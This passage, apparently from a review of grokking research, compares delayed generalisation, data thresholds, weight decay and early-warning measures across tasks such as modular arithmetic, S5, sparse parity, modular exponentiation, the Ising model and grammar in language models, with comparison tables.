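| Addition | 4,000 | 5,100 | 7,400 | 4,400 |
| Multiplication | 3,500 | 4,600 | 6,900 | 3,900 |
| Division | 6,200 | 9,800 | 9,900 | 9,100 |
| S5 | 5,400 | 7,600 | 7,700 | 20,200 |

The distance ratio gave the earliest signal on every task. In eight further runs on multiplication, this signal came before generalisation every time, by 950 steps on average. The weight norm was a late signal on the modular tasks but a very early one on S5. The two rival measures changed about 12,500 steps before generalisation on S5, though Golwala mistakenly describes this figure as the step at which they changed.

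Golwala concludes that the lead grows with the algebraic complexity of the task. But the ratio's flags all came between steps 3,500 and 6,200, while generalisation came between steps 3,900 and 20,200, so the lead was long mainly when generalisation was late. The baseline also prevents any flag before step 3,000, so a network that generalises at step 3,900 can have a lead of at most 900 steps.

The ratio therefore seems to show that a network is reorganising, but it gives little indication of how long generalisation will take. A single run on S5 also cannot show how often the flag would appear in a network that never generalises.

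### Sparse parity and the missing delay

In sparse parity, each input is a row of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. For example, if the relevant bits are 4, 17 and 31, with values −1, +1 and −1, the label is +1. The network has to learn which k bits matter, but there is no circular structure to learn as there is in modular arithmetic.

Researchers disagree about whether networks grok parity tasks. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (March 2026), Truong and colleagues trained 15 perceptrons on parities of three bits, and none showed delayed generalisation. However, *A Tale of Two Circuits* and *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* both describe grokking on sparse parity.

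| Experiment | Input bits | Training examples | Optimiser | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Norm-Separation Delay Law* | 20, 30 or 40 | "Abundant" | AdamW | 1 | No delay |
| *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) | 40 | 1,000 | Gradient descent | 0.01 | Grokking |
| *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) | Fixed | Varied | Gradient descent | Varied | All three outcomes |

The amount of training data is the best explanation for the disagreement. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* reports experiments that varied the number of training examples but kept the same perceptron, learning rate and batch size. With plenty of examples, the gap between training and held-out performance was negligible. With too few, the network never found the rule. With an intermediate number, it fitted the training set and generalised much later. Nanda and colleagues found the same three outcomes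 on the addition table and concluded that grokking requires limited data as well as regularisation.

The large difference in weight decay between the first two rows of the table probably does not explain the disagreement. PyTorch multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, which is 0.001 in the first row and 0.1 in the second, so both settings remove about 0.1% of a weight per step. The optimisers also differ, and other settings may too, so rerunning the March experiment with fewer examples would be a useful check.

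Truong and colleagues themselves point to abundant data as a reason for the missing delay on parity, but they also present the result as a success for their theory. Under their theory, a delay requires larger weights at memorisation than after generalisation. On parity, the squared norm instead grew by 64 to 97% after the network had fitted its training set. However, they measured this growth in the same runs that showed no delay, so it describes the missing delay more than it predicts it. A network that learns the rule while it is still fitting the data never reaches a purely memorising solution.

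The data threshold on sparse parity has little to do with how much information the examples contain. There are 9,880 ways to choose three bits from 40, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong choices. After 20 examples, the chance that any wrong choice remains is about 1%. A program that tried every combination could therefore almost always identify the right three bits from 20 examples, whereas a network trained by gradient descent on 1,000 examples still spends a long period memorising.

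In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, stronger weight decay let networks trained on parity generalise from fewer examples, but very strong decay stopped them from fitting the data at all. The sweeps on modular addition showed the same limits.

Internal measures can also reveal progress on parity before accuracy improves. As Chughtai and colleagues note, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* showed that networks move continuously towards the rule and that progress measures can track this during training.

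*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (June 2026) tests other results about the weight norm on parity. Truong and colleagues found that, as on modular addition, weight decay largely determined the norm at which a network generalised. A fourfold change in the learning rate changed this norm by only about 3%, but changed the time to generalise about fourfold.

Two other results from addition did not hold on parity. The norm stayed almost constant on addition as the amount of training data changed, but it drifted on parity. Holding the norm high on addition produced a slow state that no weight decay setting could reach, while on parity it had the same effect as weaker weight decay.

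In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) also report a long plateau on sparse parity under ordinary training. They attribute it to gradients that are much stronger in some directions than in others. The strong directions are enough to fit the training set, while errors in the weak directions take far longer to disappear.

They work this out for a toy problem with one strong feature of variance 1 and one weak feature of variance ε. The wait grows as 1/ε with large initial weights, but only as the logarithm of 1/ε with small ones. The toy problem reproduces the effect of initial scale seen on modular tables.

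Rescaling each layer's gradient so that training proceeds at the same speed in every direction shortened the plateau on modular addition, modular multiplication and sparse parity. Since the same change to the optimiser worked on all three, part of the delay probably has a common cause that does not depend on the algebra of the task.

### Greatest common divisors and modular exponentiation

In some number tasks, accuracy jumps suddenly even though there is no fixed training set to memorise. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (Africa, Kapoor and Sorg, 2025) builds on Charton's 2024 experiments with the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others (6 for 12 and 18). According to the paper, Charton's transformers improved in steps and often gave the same wrong prediction for all pairs with the same correct answer.

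Africa and colleagues adopted Charton's design for a new task, computing a^b modulo c, with a and b up to a million and c up to 100. Their four-layer transformer had a width of 256 and read each number as digits in base 1,000. The training program generated 300,000 examples per epoch.

The choice of examples had a large effect. In the "reciprocal" method, small values of a and b are much more common than large ones. The table gives accuracy after 2,500 epochs, on a test set in which a and b are uniform:

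| Training examples | Answers as they fall | Answers spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform a and b | 13.17% | 28.14% |
| Reciprocal a and b | 80.39% | 79.16% |

Training on many small numbers therefore improved accuracy on large ones. Similarly, in long modular sums, examples with many zeros helped networks learn the harder cases. In AlquBoj and colleagues' addition-table experiment, a skewed training set made generalisation worse. However, each residue in that experiment had its own embedding, whereas large and small numbers here share digits.

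Accuracy also rose one family of moduli at a time. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, accuracy for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 went from about 20% to 100%. Multiples of 31, 39 and 47 showed similar jumps. The Chinese remainder theorem may explain why the moduli in a family improved together. The network had already learned several moduli built from 2 and 3, so once it could work modulo 23, it had all the parts it needed for 46, 69 and 92, which are 2, 3 and 4 times 23.

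Africa and colleagues call this pattern grokking-like. It does not meet the usual definition of grokking, in which a network fits a fixed training set and only later generalises. The network could still have memorised some examples, because small numbers recur so often. In one sample of 10,012 examples with the answer 91, only 512 were distinct.

The embeddings showed no clear structure after the jump at 23. Africa and colleagues looked at only the two or three directions in which the embeddings vary most, and coloured the points by properties such as parity and smallest prime factor. This test could miss a set of weak waves, so the result does not rule out Fourier features.

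### The Ising model

The Ising model, which is not strictly an algorithmic dataset, is a simplified magnet: a grid of cells that each have a spin of +1 or −1. Its energy is lower when more neighbouring spins agree. Manning-Coe and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, to tell ordered grids from disordered ones, using 300 snapshots of a 16 × 16 grid. Snapshots were labelled by the temperature of the simulation, and for about a tenth of them the image does not determine the label. Held-out accuracy therefore levelled off at around 95%.

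On the Ising task, generalisation was delayed when the initial weights were multiplied by about 3 or more, compared with 0.4 for modular addition. Ordinary initial weights therefore led to grokking on addition but not on the Ising task, although the networks and training settings also differed.

On the Ising task, networks that grokked and networks that learned steadily both came to rely on the energy of the snapshot. The correlation between the hidden units and the energy did not improve until the network began to generalise, whereas on modular addition the Fourier structure had kept improving during the plateau. Before the Ising network generalised, training mostly moved its weights straight towards zero. So hidden progress is not a universal feature of grokking, unless another measure would have revealed it on the Ising task.

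Hutchison and Yevick (2025), in *Grokking in the Ising Model*, used labels that follow an exact rule. They calculated the energy of 4,000 grids of 8 × 8 spins and sorted them into four equal energy ranges. Their perceptron had four hidden layers of 48 units, with initial weights seven times the usual size. Held-out accuracy stayed near 55% for about 10,000 epochs after the network overfitted, then rose to about 83%.

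Weight decay had much the same effect as on modular tables. Accuracy stayed at 55% without it, and stronger decay shortened the delay before generalisation. The usual initial weights suppressed grokking, and so did randomly switching off as few as 4% of the hidden units during training. Generalisation was much less complete than on an addition table, and most of the remaining wrong answers were off by one energy range.

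In another test, Hutchison and Yevick flipped two of the 64 spins in each training grid. About 80% of the grids stayed in the same energy range, so copying each original grid's label would have scored about 80%. The network scored only 55% when overfitted and about 85% after grokking. Before grokking, it had evidently memorised details too specific to carry over even to nearly identical grids.

### Grammar in language models

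Natural text has no complete table of examples to divide into training and validation sets, so researchers need a substitute. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text and tested whether they preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They counted a test pair as "training" if its key phrase appeared word for word in the web text, and as "validation" if it did not. On five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on the training group 100 to 900 steps before the validation group. This split is only a proxy, because the models never train on the test pairs themselves, and a model not trained on "this sketch" has still trained on many other phrases that follow the same rule. A phrase also counts as seen if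 it appears at any point in the 2,000 training steps, even after the model already prefers the grammatical sentence. Phrases in the training group probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier. Random splits of the same size did not reproduce the lag, but they do not control for word frequency. The researchers also kept only patterns with a statistically significant lag in at least two runs, so their results cannot be used to estimate how common such lags are.

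### The five findings compared

A blank cell means that none of the experiments described above gave a result for that combination.

| Dataset | Delay after fitting | Data threshold | Weight decay helps | Fourier-like features | Early-warning measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other operations modulo 97 | Yes, for many | Yes, but one polynomial failed even at 95% | Yes, for division | Yes, for several operations | Distance ratio led on multiplication and division |
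| Permutations (S5) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a generalised form, though the mechanism is disputed | Three measures led, in one run |
| Sparse parity | Only with limited data | Yes | Yes, up to a point | No, the network selects relevant bits | Yes, progress measures changed before accuracy |
| Greatest common divisor | Sudden steps in accuracy | | | | |
| Modular exponentiation | Sudden steps, but no fixed training set | | | No clear structure found | |
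| Ising model | Yes, with enlarged initial weights | | Yes | No, the network learns the energy | No progress found during the plateau |
| Grammar in language models | A lag between proxy groups | | | | |
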